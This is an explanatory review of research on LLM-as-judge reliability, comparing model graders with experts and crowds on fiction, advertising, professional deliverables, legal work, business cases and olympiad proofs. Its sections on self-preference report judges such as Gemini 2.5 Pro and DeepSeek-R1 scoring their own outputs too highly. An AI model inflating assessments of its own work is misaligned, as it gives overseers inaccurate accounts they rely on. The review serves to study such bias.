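The average is 57.8%, with margins of up to six points for each judge. This isn't evidence of improvement over 53.9%, because the two tests used different pairs and different judges, and the newer one has no Claude or Gemini model. GPT-5.2 did worse than Qwen3-32B here, though it is far more capable at most things.

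DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs when the order of the two pieces was swapped, but when it chose the same piece in both orders, it was right about 72% of the time. It did so on only about 100 pairs, so the true figure could be nearer 63%. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict but was barely better than guessing. Developers who use a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash should run each pair in both orders and discard the contradictory verdicts.

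### Advertising ideas

Single verdicts matter less if the aim is to find out which model writes best. For search results, judges that got many labels wrong still ranked systems well. But language-model judges did not rank models well in Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), *Creativity Benchmark*. In that study, 678 people working in advertising, marketing and strategy made 11,012 blind comparisons of campaign ideas and consumer insights by 16 models. Bhat and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking for each of three types of brief, then had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same pairs.

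Spearman's rho between the judges' rankings and the practitioners' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. Each judge used three prompts: one based on agency strategists' criteria, one that rewarded surprise, and one that balanced creativity with craft. The average rho ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 across prompts (averaged over judges and briefs) and from 0.23 to 0.43 across the three judges (averaged over prompts and briefs). Changing the judge therefore made more difference than changing the prompt, and no prompt was best for every judge.

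Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace practitioners. But the practitioners' own ranking was uncertain, because the 16 models were so close that the best would beat the worst in only about 61% of comparisons. Each model had roughly 460 votes for each type of brief, and a rough calculation suggests that a second panel of the same size would produce a ranking that correlates with the first at only about 0.6. Claude's correlation of 0.60 to 0.63 on the most unconventional briefs is about as high. Most of the other results are well below that, although with 16 models any single correlation is very uncertain. A common error among the judges was to put OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the practitioners placed it in the middle.

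### Professional writers and ordinary readers

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the two groups directly. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) from a leading American programme. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) explains that choosing such writers is practical because the MFA is the highest degree in the field and its graduates are easier to find systematically than self-taught writers.

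The 28 writers imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions. The writers and 131 college-educated lay readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. No writer judged their own work. The writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay readers preferred it in 44.0%.

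With 150 pairs, 44% isn't clearly different from an even split, so the lay readers may have had no preference between human and machine writing. The gap between lay readers and experts is much too large to be chance. Part of it could come from shared training, since the experts and the people whose work they judged came from the same kind of programme. In explaining their choices, lay readers mostly praised flow, clarity and text that was easier to follow, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

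### Which group a model judge resembles

The diet and mental-health study suggested that GPT-4's evaluations were closer to lay people's than to experts'. For writing, which group a model matches more closely seems to depend on the evaluation task.

The best result for model judges comes from *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-six professional writers read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and passages written by models, and marked whether expressions were original and whether they made sense in context. The researchers then asked models to find the same expressions. GPT-5 reached an F1 score of about 41 on original expressions, compared with 10 for random picks. On expressions that didn't make sense in context, it scored only about 14, compared with 2 for random picks.

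Saakyan and colleagues next had GPT-5 count the original expressions in passages from another dataset, in which expert writers had made 450 comparisons. The writers tended to prefer the passage with more original expressions for its length, with an odds ratio of 1.88. For an otherwise even pair, a one-step advantage on the novelty scale raises a passage's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 65%. In an equally large set of crowd votes, the odds ratio was 1.24, which raises that chance to only about 55%, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5's judgments of novelty therefore seem to match the writers' preferences better than the crowd's.

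The expert and crowd results aren't directly comparable, because each expert pair set a human imitation against a model's, while both texts in each crowd pair came from models. If the writers mostly preferred the human version, as in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, the novelty count may have predicted their choices partly by distinguishing human from machine prose. GPT-5's counts of expressions that didn't fit predicted the crowd's choices but not the writers', so it apparently detects awkwardness that bothers ordinary readers but misses what bothers professionals.

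In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two LLM judges of summaries also agreed more with experts than with crowd workers on every criterion except fluency. But unlike fiction, summaries can be checked against a source text.

### Verifiable, articulable and tacit preferences

The writers' explanations raise the question of how much of their taste anyone could write into a prompt. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure this for seven fields. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of what people had chosen, such as stories that readers voted for, papers that conferences accepted, and code that maintainers merged. They built three predictors for each kind of choice.

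- The verifiable predictor uses only computer programs. For a story, one program measures paragraphing and how densely the action builds.
- The articulable predictor adds criteria written in words, which a language model scores. Examples for stories are "no stumbles read aloud" and "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
- The full predictor is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the texts and the choices themselves as well as the scores.

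Each gets an AUC for telling chosen texts from unchosen ones, with 0.5 for guessing. The share of predictable preference that stated criteria capture is

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{AUC_{articulable} - 0.5}{AUC_{full} - 0.5}$$

For votes on Reddit stories, the stated criteria reached 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives a share of 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The remaining 43% is what the full predictor learned from the choices but the criteria didn't capture. Spangher and colleagues call this an articulability gap and avoid claiming that it is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't explain.

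| What people chose | Share captured by stated criteria |
|---|---|
| Stories on curated "best of" lists | all of it |
| Stories with the most reader votes | 57% |
| Jokes with the most votes | about 85% |
| Mathematics, depending on the task | 74% to 92% |
| Software, depending on the task | 72% to 92% |
| Research papers: prizes | 64% |
| Research papers: acceptance | 61% |
| Research papers: citations | 58% |

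Programs alone captured 13% to 80% of predictable preference, depending on the field. Creative writing and peer review had the largest articulability gaps. In humour, criteria such as misdirection and shareability surprisingly explained most of what people laughed at.

The gap for stories may be smaller than 43%. The full predictor can use features unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a story. Its AUC fell towards 0.73 as Spangher and colleagues removed more of these features, and the articulable predictor's AUC rose towards 0.668 as they added more criteria. At those limits, the articulable share would be 73%, leaving a gap of 27%.

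The first two rows of the table, which are the most relevant to professional judgement, show a large gap for crowd votes and none for curated lists. Across fields, expert curators' choices were also the easiest to put into words, and gaps tended to grow with the number of people involved. So in fiction, the hard-to-state taste this method finds is mainly the crowd's. But curators' choices were often also the least predictable. If an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't learn what curators saw in a story, the method would find no gap even if much of their taste was tacit.

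### Whether a prompt can convey what experts can't state

The case against prompting is that experts can't state everything they respond to, and instructions can give a model judge only the criteria that someone has stated.

Some evidence fits this. Judges do well on features that are easy to describe. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge labelling stories for features such as genre, tone and completeness matched the human consensus 89.9% of the time, and people matched each other 91.6% of the time. In LongJudgeBench, a rubric raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, but barely changed it on creative writing (57.7% and 57.8%). Spangher and colleagues also tried to close the gap by rewording every criterion until it stopped improving, which added at most 0.05 to the AUC. They estimate that an ideal judge would add at most another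 0.03. On the story votes, using 144 criteria instead of 8 raised the AUC only from 0.607 to 0.665.

However, their criteria came from existing guidance and from models, and no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. Some of what nobody has stated could still be put into words. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges fell short of human raters where a rubric's levels depended on background knowledge, such as how well language learners usually write. A sentence or two could supply some of that knowledge. Even the two people who examined texts with large gaps could name much of what those texts had in common, including clarity, a twist at the end and novelty. Novelty is hard for a judge to assess from one story because it depends on what else people have written.

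A prompt can contain examples as well as instructions, and examples may convey things that nobody has put into words, but the evidence is discouraging. When Saakyan and colleagues added about 15 marked expressions from three passages, the models were hardly any better at finding original or ill-fitting expressions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who studied writing rather than judging, gave each model 20 excerpts by the author it was imitating and a description of the style by doctoral students in English. The expert judges still preferred the human writers' work in five pairs out of six. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the judges preferred the machine's version 62% of the time.

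So examples can convey style that a description leaves out, at least when there are many of them. Training used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompts, so this second test can't show whether training works better than prompting or whether 20 excerpts were too few. The test covered only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models. Learning to judge writing from labelled examples may also differ from learning to imitate an author's style.

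The other objection is that the model may have already learned much of this taste from the fiction and criticism in its training data, in which case an instruction only has to tell the model to use it. "No stumbles read aloud" barely describes rhythm, so a judge can apply it only if it already has some sense of how prose sounds. Saakyan and colleagues' results support this. GPT-5 found original expressions about four times as well as random picks, and the smaller models they trained on the writers' annotations did worse than large models that were only prompted.

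A model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading, may contain information that its scores don't reflect. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, agreement with experts' fluency scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was negative for both judges. Simple predictors trained on the judges' internal activity reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60. Some of this large improvement may come from learning how generous the experts were, because the predictors were trained on expert scores and the judges had marked fluency much lower than the experts did. That generosity is easy to state and has little to do with tacit taste.

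## Professional work: overall preference and detailed rubrics

Two studies of professional work measured how often a model judge agrees with experts. The rate was 65.7% in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and 96.2% in Google DeepMind's *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026). The MKA judge is a newer model, but most of the difference probably comes from what each judge was asked to do. GDPval's judge chose the better of two pieces of work overall, while MKA's checked whether a piece of work met specific criteria that experts had already written.

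### Choosing between two deliverables

GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them. A task takes an expert about seven hours and usually produces a file, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck (the "deliverable"). For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a professional's deliverable with a model's, without being told which was which. The comparisons took over an hour each on average, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

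A verdict becomes a score of 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is the expert's score and $A$ the automated grader's, their agreement on one comparison is

$$1 - |H - A|$$

Two raters who pick opposite winners therefore score zero, and they score half a point if only one of them calls a tie. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. These figures can fairly be compared because both measure agreement between individual raters. Both exclude 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, for example because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python.

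Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts. Its agreement rate is 93% of theirs, but both figures include agreement by chance, so the grader may be less close to the experts than it appears.

### How much of the agreement is chance

Suppose two raters ignore the deliverables and give wins, ties and losses at random, with the same shares $w$, $t$ and $l$. Their expected agreement is

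$$P_e = 1 - 2wl - t(1-t)$$

The next table applies this to five of the seven models in the study, treating every comparison as a win or a loss.

| Model | Published win rate | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (ties counted as wins) | 47.6% | 50% |

The five win rates average 32.7%, which gives a chance agreement of 56% over all the comparisons. The experts' 70.8% agreement is about 34% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the grader's 65.7% is about 22% of the way. The grader therefore achieves roughly two thirds of the experts' agreement beyond chance, compared with 93% of their raw agreement.

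This is a rough estimate. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, chance agreement would be between 53% and 60%, depending on whether the published win rates include ties. The grader would then achieve 50% to 70% of the experts' agreement beyond chance. The estimate also assumes that the grader prefers the model's work about as often as the experts do. Under any of these assumptions, a five-point gap is large, because the experts' own agreement is only 11 to 17 points above chance.

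The table also helps explain why agreement was highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues say that those models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, which is surely true. But two raters who both assumed that GPT-4o always loses would also agree every time, even if they never looked at the work.

The low human baseline reflects real disagreement about quality. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they judged GPT-5's version better in about 23% of their ratings.

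### Whether kappa and alpha suit these scores

Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a chance-corrected coefficient. They argue that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the scores are ordinal: a tie ranks between a loss and a win. This is a fair objection to ordinary Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, but not to weighted kappa or the ordinal form of alpha. Correcting GDPval's own measure for chance gives a weighted kappa in which each disagreement is weighted by $|H - A|$.

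An invented set of 100 comparisons, with agreement close to the published figure, shows what the coefficients would look like.

| | Expert: model loses | Expert: tie | Expert: model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: model loses | 41 | 4 | 13 |
| Grader: tie | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader: model wins | 13 | 4 | 15 |

The two sides pick opposite winners 26 times, and 16 times only one of them declares a tie. The average distance between their scores is (26 × 1 + 16 × 0.5)/100 = 0.34, so agreement by GDPval's formula is 66%. The distance expected by chance is 0.46, which gives

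$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{0.34}{0.46} \approx 0.26$$

Ordinal alpha is 0.29 and ordinary kappa is 0.24. All three coefficients are easy to calculate and have similar values. Reporting any of them would have shown more clearly than "66%" that the grader is a weak substitute for an expert on a single deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues do say they don't consider it a full substitute.

### Self-preference

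GDPval's grader agreed less well with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models, and came closest to the human baseline on models from other companies. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. That is plausible for a grader built on GPT-5, but the agreement measure, $1 - |H - A|$, would fall just as much if the grader were too harsh on OpenAI's models. Comparing the grader's average score for each model with the experts' average would show whether it favours OpenAI's models.

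A judge that picks its own answers more often than other judges pick them may be right to, if its answers are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, accounts for this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gives the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. This included a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

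Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so a judge can favor its own answers without being told which ones they are. It may respond to familiar wording or make the same factual errors when it judges as when it writes. The panel also consisted of models, so the study measures how far a judge departs from other models' judgments, not from clinicians'.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested self-preference without prose. Each model selected a set of constraints for a story from a shared list, and ten models then judged the selections. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias against their own selections remained after adjusting for quality and each judge's severity. When the selections were labeled, the judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered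 the scores of those marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

These results are compatible, and suggest that much of the preference in blind tests comes from the written answer itself, while a label adds a separate bias. Removing names from files is still worthwhile because it's easy, but a developer can't assume that it makes a judge neutral about its own work. Using a different model from the same company may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models in their own family and models that behave similarly.

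A rubric leaves less room for preference but apparently doesn't eliminate it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* and *Who Judges Matters* both cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which found that self-preference persists even when the criteria are fully objective.

### Checking criteria that state the answer

MKA has 200 tasks that depend on images, such as blueprints, X-rays and maps. For each one, a professional with at least five years' experience spent three to eight hours collecting the files, doing the task and writing a rubric. A second expert in the same job then reviewed it. The rubrics average 71 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5.

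The judge is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, working as an agent with tools. It can turn pages into images to check their layout, and run code to inspect what an image doesn't show, such as spreadsheet formulas. For each criterion, it returns a pass or fail, a justification, and the supporting files. It has no web access and doesn't receive the blueprints or other source files.

The judge can grade a report without the source documents because each criterion states the expected value, tolerance or property. For example, a criterion might be that the report gives the floor area as 412 square metres, to within 1%. An expert had to read the floor plan to write that criterion, so the judge only has to find the number in the report.

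Singh and colleagues checked the judge on one deliverable from each of 50 tasks. Three experts, who didn't know which model had produced the work, independently gave a verdict on every selected criterion. Unlike the judge, they could see the source files.

| | Agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and an expert | 96.2% | 0.91 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Two experts | 99.8% | 0.996 (Fleiss' kappa) |

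About 70% of verdicts were passes, so chance agreement was 57.6%, close to the estimate for GDPval. The high figure therefore doesn't come from an imbalance between passes and fails.

The judge's gap from the experts is 3.6 points in MKA and 5.1 in GDPval. GDPval's experts often disagreed, so some of the grader's apparent errors may be defensible opinions, whereas MKA's experts were unanimous on 99.7% of criteria, so nearly all of the judge's disagreements with them are mistakes. The MKA judge was wrong on 3.8% of criteria, which would mean about two or three wrong verdicts on a typical rubric of 71. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. In some of the wrong passes, it gave credit for a correct value that appeared somewhere in the work, although the model's final answer was different. The judge's errors hardly affect the total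 score, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.966 with the experts' totals, but they would make any rule that a deliverable must pass every criterion unreliable.

Singh and colleagues gave the experts in this check only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, which make up 52% of all criteria and 72% of the total weight. They also removed redundant passes from high-scoring work to better balance passes and failures in the sample. Removing those passes probably made the test harder. However, the less important criteria remain untested, and Singh and colleagues warn that agreement could differ on minor formatting checks.

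As in MKA, agreement on narrow criteria was high in *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), which tests software engineering. Three model judges had kappas of 0.78 to 0.88 with people on 200 verdicts. Expert reviewers had already removed criteria that at least two of three considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. By contrast, physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench's criteria, many of which call for more interpretation.

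### Agreement on criteria and overall preference

GDPval's experts decided what mattered while comparing the work, whereas MKA's experts decided beforehand, and the judge's prompt includes their decisions as a rubric. MKA's 96.2% therefore measures how accurately the judge applies expert judgement it has been given. It doesn't show whether the judge could have supplied that judgement itself, or whether another expert would have written the same rubric.

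Agreement on individual criteria also doesn't show that the better deliverable gets the higher total. For example, a rubric could give five points for the right recommendation and one point for each of ten smaller requirements. If report A meets all ten but recommends the wrong thing, it scores 10 out of 15. If report B makes the right recommendation and meets four of the smaller requirements, it scores 9. The judge and the experts could agree on which criteria each report meets, and every expert could still prefer B.

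This could easily happen with long rubrics. Judging by the average number and weight of MKA's criteria, a typical rubric is worth about 187 points, so a single criterion can change the score by at most 2.7 percentage points. A serious mistake will often affect several criteria, but the score may not fall as much as a client would think it should.

Results on GDPval's tasks hint at such a gap. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon do the tasks with and without a tool for viewing images, and graded the work against rubrics that experts had written for GDPval. It scored 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without it. In the original study, however, formatting errors were the main reason experts rejected GPT-5's work. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files as images, among other things, raised its win rate with experts by five points. Gemini may need to look at its work less than GPT-5 did,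 but the rubrics may also give too little weight to appearance, which the experts cared about.

### Lawyers' scores and lawyers' choices

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric totals and overall choices on the same 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the work under instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. On each task, some of the 51 practising lawyers scored the work with an expert-written rubric, and others chose the better piece in each pair.

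| | Rubric | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level won, single comparisons | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Spearman's rho with the intended order, lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look bigger than it is for any one lawyer, because pooling many lawyers' choices turns a modest advantage into an almost perfect ranking. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If their choices were independent, a majority of 17 people who are each right 66.9% of the time would be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each person were right 54.2% of the time.

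Length also explains a lot of the result. The higher-level work was usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which piece was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that part would lower the lawyers' 66.9% to about 56%, barely above the rubric's 54.2%, though the rubric's figure has not been adjusted for length. Some of the preference for longer work may be justified, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions, but the study still gives much weaker evidence for overall choices than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests.

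The more secure finding is that these rubrics separated the three levels poorly. In about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, work at two different levels earned the same points. The rubrics were judged against the quality that the prompts asked for, which isn't necessarily what a senior lawyer would prefer. The lawyers themselves agreed with their colleagues' majority choice only 66.2% of the time.

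Yang and colleagues gave the same evaluations to GPT-5.4. The average rank correlation between its ordering of the three levels and the lawyers' ordering was 0.200 when both used rubrics and 0.375 when both made choices. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.242 and 0.611. The low rubric figures are partly to be expected because the lawyers' own rubric scores contained so little information about the levels. GPT-5.4's deductions for faults cancelled out much of what better work had gained. Removing them substantially improved its ordering, whereas removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference.

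A rubric that suits the task can bring a judge closer to people's overall choices. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), which describes the search system of the Chinese AI assistant Yuanbao, tested a model on 2,000 pairs of result sets in which people had chosen the better set. The model agreed with them on 68.7% of pairs when it scored each set directly and on 79.3% when it used a rubric. Removing the criteria that penalise faults lowered agreement to 72.8%, so penalties helped this judge, although they hurt GPT-5.4's performance in law. Giving every criterion equal weight lowered agreement only to 79.0%, a difference well within sampling error.

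The people in that test judged usefulness, freshness and authority, and the rubric presumably covered much the same things. Listing everything that makes a legal memo persuasive is harder. The direct scores also came from rating one set at a time, so the result doesn't show that a rubric works better than directly comparing two sets.

Having experts write a rubric doesn't guarantee that it's good either. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports confirmed errors in some expert rubrics for financial research. Three experienced analysts compared expert rubrics with automatically generated ones for 45 queries, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones. But they were choosing which rubric they would rather grade with, so their preference doesn't show that the generated rubrics' total scores match their own judgments of the finished work.

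### Business cases with independently written rubrics

Agreement looks much lower when human graders write their own rubrics instead of using the judge's. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. A language model turned each instructor's solution into a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers against it. To validate the scores, three people with experience grading business cases wrote their own rubrics and graded the same answers before seeing the automated rubric or score.

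The judge's scores had a Spearman's rho of 0.54 with the human scores and were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. The judge's score was within ten points of a human's in 40% of comparisons, and two humans' scores were within ten points of each other in 46.7%. These figures are weak evidence of near-parity because they come from only ten answers. With three human graders, that gives 30 comparisons of each kind, so the two percentages correspond to 12 and 14 comparisons. Even if all 30 human scores were independent, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for rho would run from about 0.2 to 0.75.

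The 0.54 also measures more than MKA's 96.2% does. It falls if the judge misapplies a criterion or if the graders and the automatic process disagree about what a good answer should contain. The human rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two people's rubrics for the same question typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. On one question, the human scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%. MKA avoided this source of disagreement by giving everyone the same rubric, much like a marking scheme for a mathematical proof.

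The graders viewed the automated scores more favorably after seeing them. They rated 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the automated score or considered it equivalent to their own. A plausible explanation next to a score can make the score seem reasonable, so the scores the graders gave blind are better evidence.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had headline scores of 87.2% and 88.4%. If the judge scored both 6.4 points too high, the corrected scores would be about 81% and 82%, in the same order. As with HealthBench, the scores also don't reflect errors that no criterion covers.

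Patel and colleagues then had small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade the answers of the three main models, one from each company. All three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, and the gaps between the models' average scores were almost identical across judges. If each judge had strongly favoured its own company's model, those gaps would have differed. The judges all agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions. So with a detailed rubric and a reference solution, judges' preference for their own company's model had little effect on the overall comparison, though the choice of judge often changed which answer scored higher on a particular question.

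## Mathematical proofs: what a reference solution and a marking scheme add

A model judge given only a problem and a proof tends to give bad proofs too many points. A marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points on that problem, cuts the error of a typical judge by about 40%. A reference solution alone helps much less. The scheme helps partly because it includes the conventions the human graders followed, so it helps less when the graders used a different scheme.

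### Points from 0 to 7

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marks each problem from 0 to 7, and most research on grading proofs uses the same scale. Broadly, a wrong proof gets 0, partial progress 1 to 3, a nearly complete proof 4 to 6 and a correct proof 7. A marking scheme awards points for particular steps, lists observations that earn nothing, and sets deductions or upper limits on the score. One scheme for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem, for example, gives two points for a key counting argument and at most three to a proof that stops there.

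Graders agree far more on proofs than on papers or fiction. The main evidence comes from ProofBench, a set of graded proofs that Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. When two experts graded the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Grayzel (2026), who reused the data in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reports that just over half of the grades were 0 or 1 and 22% were 6 or 7. With that distribution, the scores of two unrelated proofs would be within a point roughly 40% of the time. By contrast, ICLR reviewers' scores for the same paper were almost no closer than scores for unrelated papers.

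Graders can check whether a step in a proof follows from the previous one, and a marking scheme sets in advance how much credit an incomplete proof gets. Readers judging a short story have neither of these aids. However, the 87.5% probably overstates how well two mathematicians would agree independently, because ProofBench's graders had practised together, used the same schemes, and could look at an AI-generated assessment before choosing a grade.

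### The ProofBench experiment

Ma and colleagues took 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, for a total of 435 proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. The graders treated the scheme as a guide, so they could credit valid methods it didn't cover.

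Six models then judged the proofs. Each saw the problem alone, with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, or with both. The table gives the results for o3, the best judge when given both, and the plain average over all six judges. Average error is the average distance from the experts' grade in either direction, and a positive bias means the judge was too generous.

| Material given with the problem | Average error: o3 | Average error: six judges | Bias: o3 | Bias: six judges | Kendall's tau: o3 | Kendall's tau: six judges |
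|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 2.21 | +0.92 | +1.70 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.88 | +0.48 | +1.31 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.26 | −0.38 | +0.22 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.38 | −0.01 | +0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The errors in the first row are very large. The experts' average grade was about 2.4, so a judge that gave every proof a zero would have an average error of about 2.4. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had larger errors than that when they saw only the problem. Under the same condition, o3 was within a point of the experts on 49.5% of proofs, compared with 50% for a judge that always gives zero. With both the reference solution and the marking scheme, o3 reached 76.5%.

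Tau rises much less than the error falls, at least for o3. Tau is also a rough measure here, because it compares the three proofs of each problem with each other, which gives only three pairs per problem.

Adding the reference solution to the scheme improved o3's marking but increased the average error of the other five judges. It made all six more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This helped o3, which was too strict with the scheme alone, but most of the others were already too generous.

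Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 used too little of the scale. It overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, its scores were 0.8 points lower than when it had those materials.

### Where the gain came from

| Change | Reduction in average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving o3 both materials | 0.72 |
| Giving o3 the reference solution and a newly written scheme | 0.48 to 0.52 |
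| Best instead of worst of three wordings, o3 | 0.13 |
| Best instead of worst of three wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 |
| Using o3 instead of GPT-4o, both with full materials | 1.23 |
| Using o3 instead of o4-mini, both with full materials | 0.40 |
| Taking the median of five o3 runs | 0.06 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most, then the materials, then the wording. Model choice ranks first because of GPT-4o, the only one of the six judges that doesn't reason at length before answering. With full materials, the other five differed from one another by at most 0.40 points, while the materials reduced each judge's error by 0.55 to 1.49 points. Anyone choosing among reasoning models would therefore gain more from obtaining a good marking scheme than from switching models.

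The second row of the table matters for applying these results elsewhere, because the judge normally had the same marking scheme as the human graders. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, written by Gemini or by o3 itself, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The error with the reference solution alone was 1.33, so changing the scheme lost more than half of the improvement the original one had brought. Sharing the scheme is legitimate at a competition, where every grader is supposed to follow it. But a judge with a newly written scheme can't be expected to match graders who followed a different one, or none.

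Averaging several runs improved the ranking more than it reduced the error. The mean of five o3 runs had a tau of 0.58, compared with 0.51 for a typical single run. The final system, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs, each given both the reference solution and the marking scheme. To test it in use, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had several judges pick the best one. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points, while picking by the experts' grades would have given 4.62. The picks of an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, largely because it couldn't separate good partial proofs from poor ones.

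Some models still overrated their own proofs when given both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high and DeepSeek-R1 scored its own 0.99 points too high, while o3 scored its own 0.37 points too low.

### Pass or fail with cheap judges

Users often need to know only whether a proof is essentially right. Grayzel tested this judgment on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems that Luong and colleagues published in 2025. The judges saw a reference solution and a general description of what deserves 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, but no marking scheme for the specific problem. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass. The table covers a random sample of 200 proofs.

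| Judge | Same pass/fail verdict as experts | Cohen's kappa | Spearman's rho with experts' scores | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | 0.71 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | 0.68 | $0.71 |
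| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | – | – |

The two best cheap judges were at most five percentage points worse than the expensive ones, although GPT-OSS-120B's figure was the highest of four runs that averaged 85.1%. The order among the cheap judges means little because it changed between tests. DeepSeek led on the full 1,000 proofs, and Gemma, the weakest here, was the best single judge when Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench. Kappas on ProofBench ranged from 0.61 to 0.73, again without marking schemes. So a judge with a reference solution can do fairly well on pass or fail. The scheme probably matters most for partial credit, but Grayzel didn't run the same judges with the schemes to test this.

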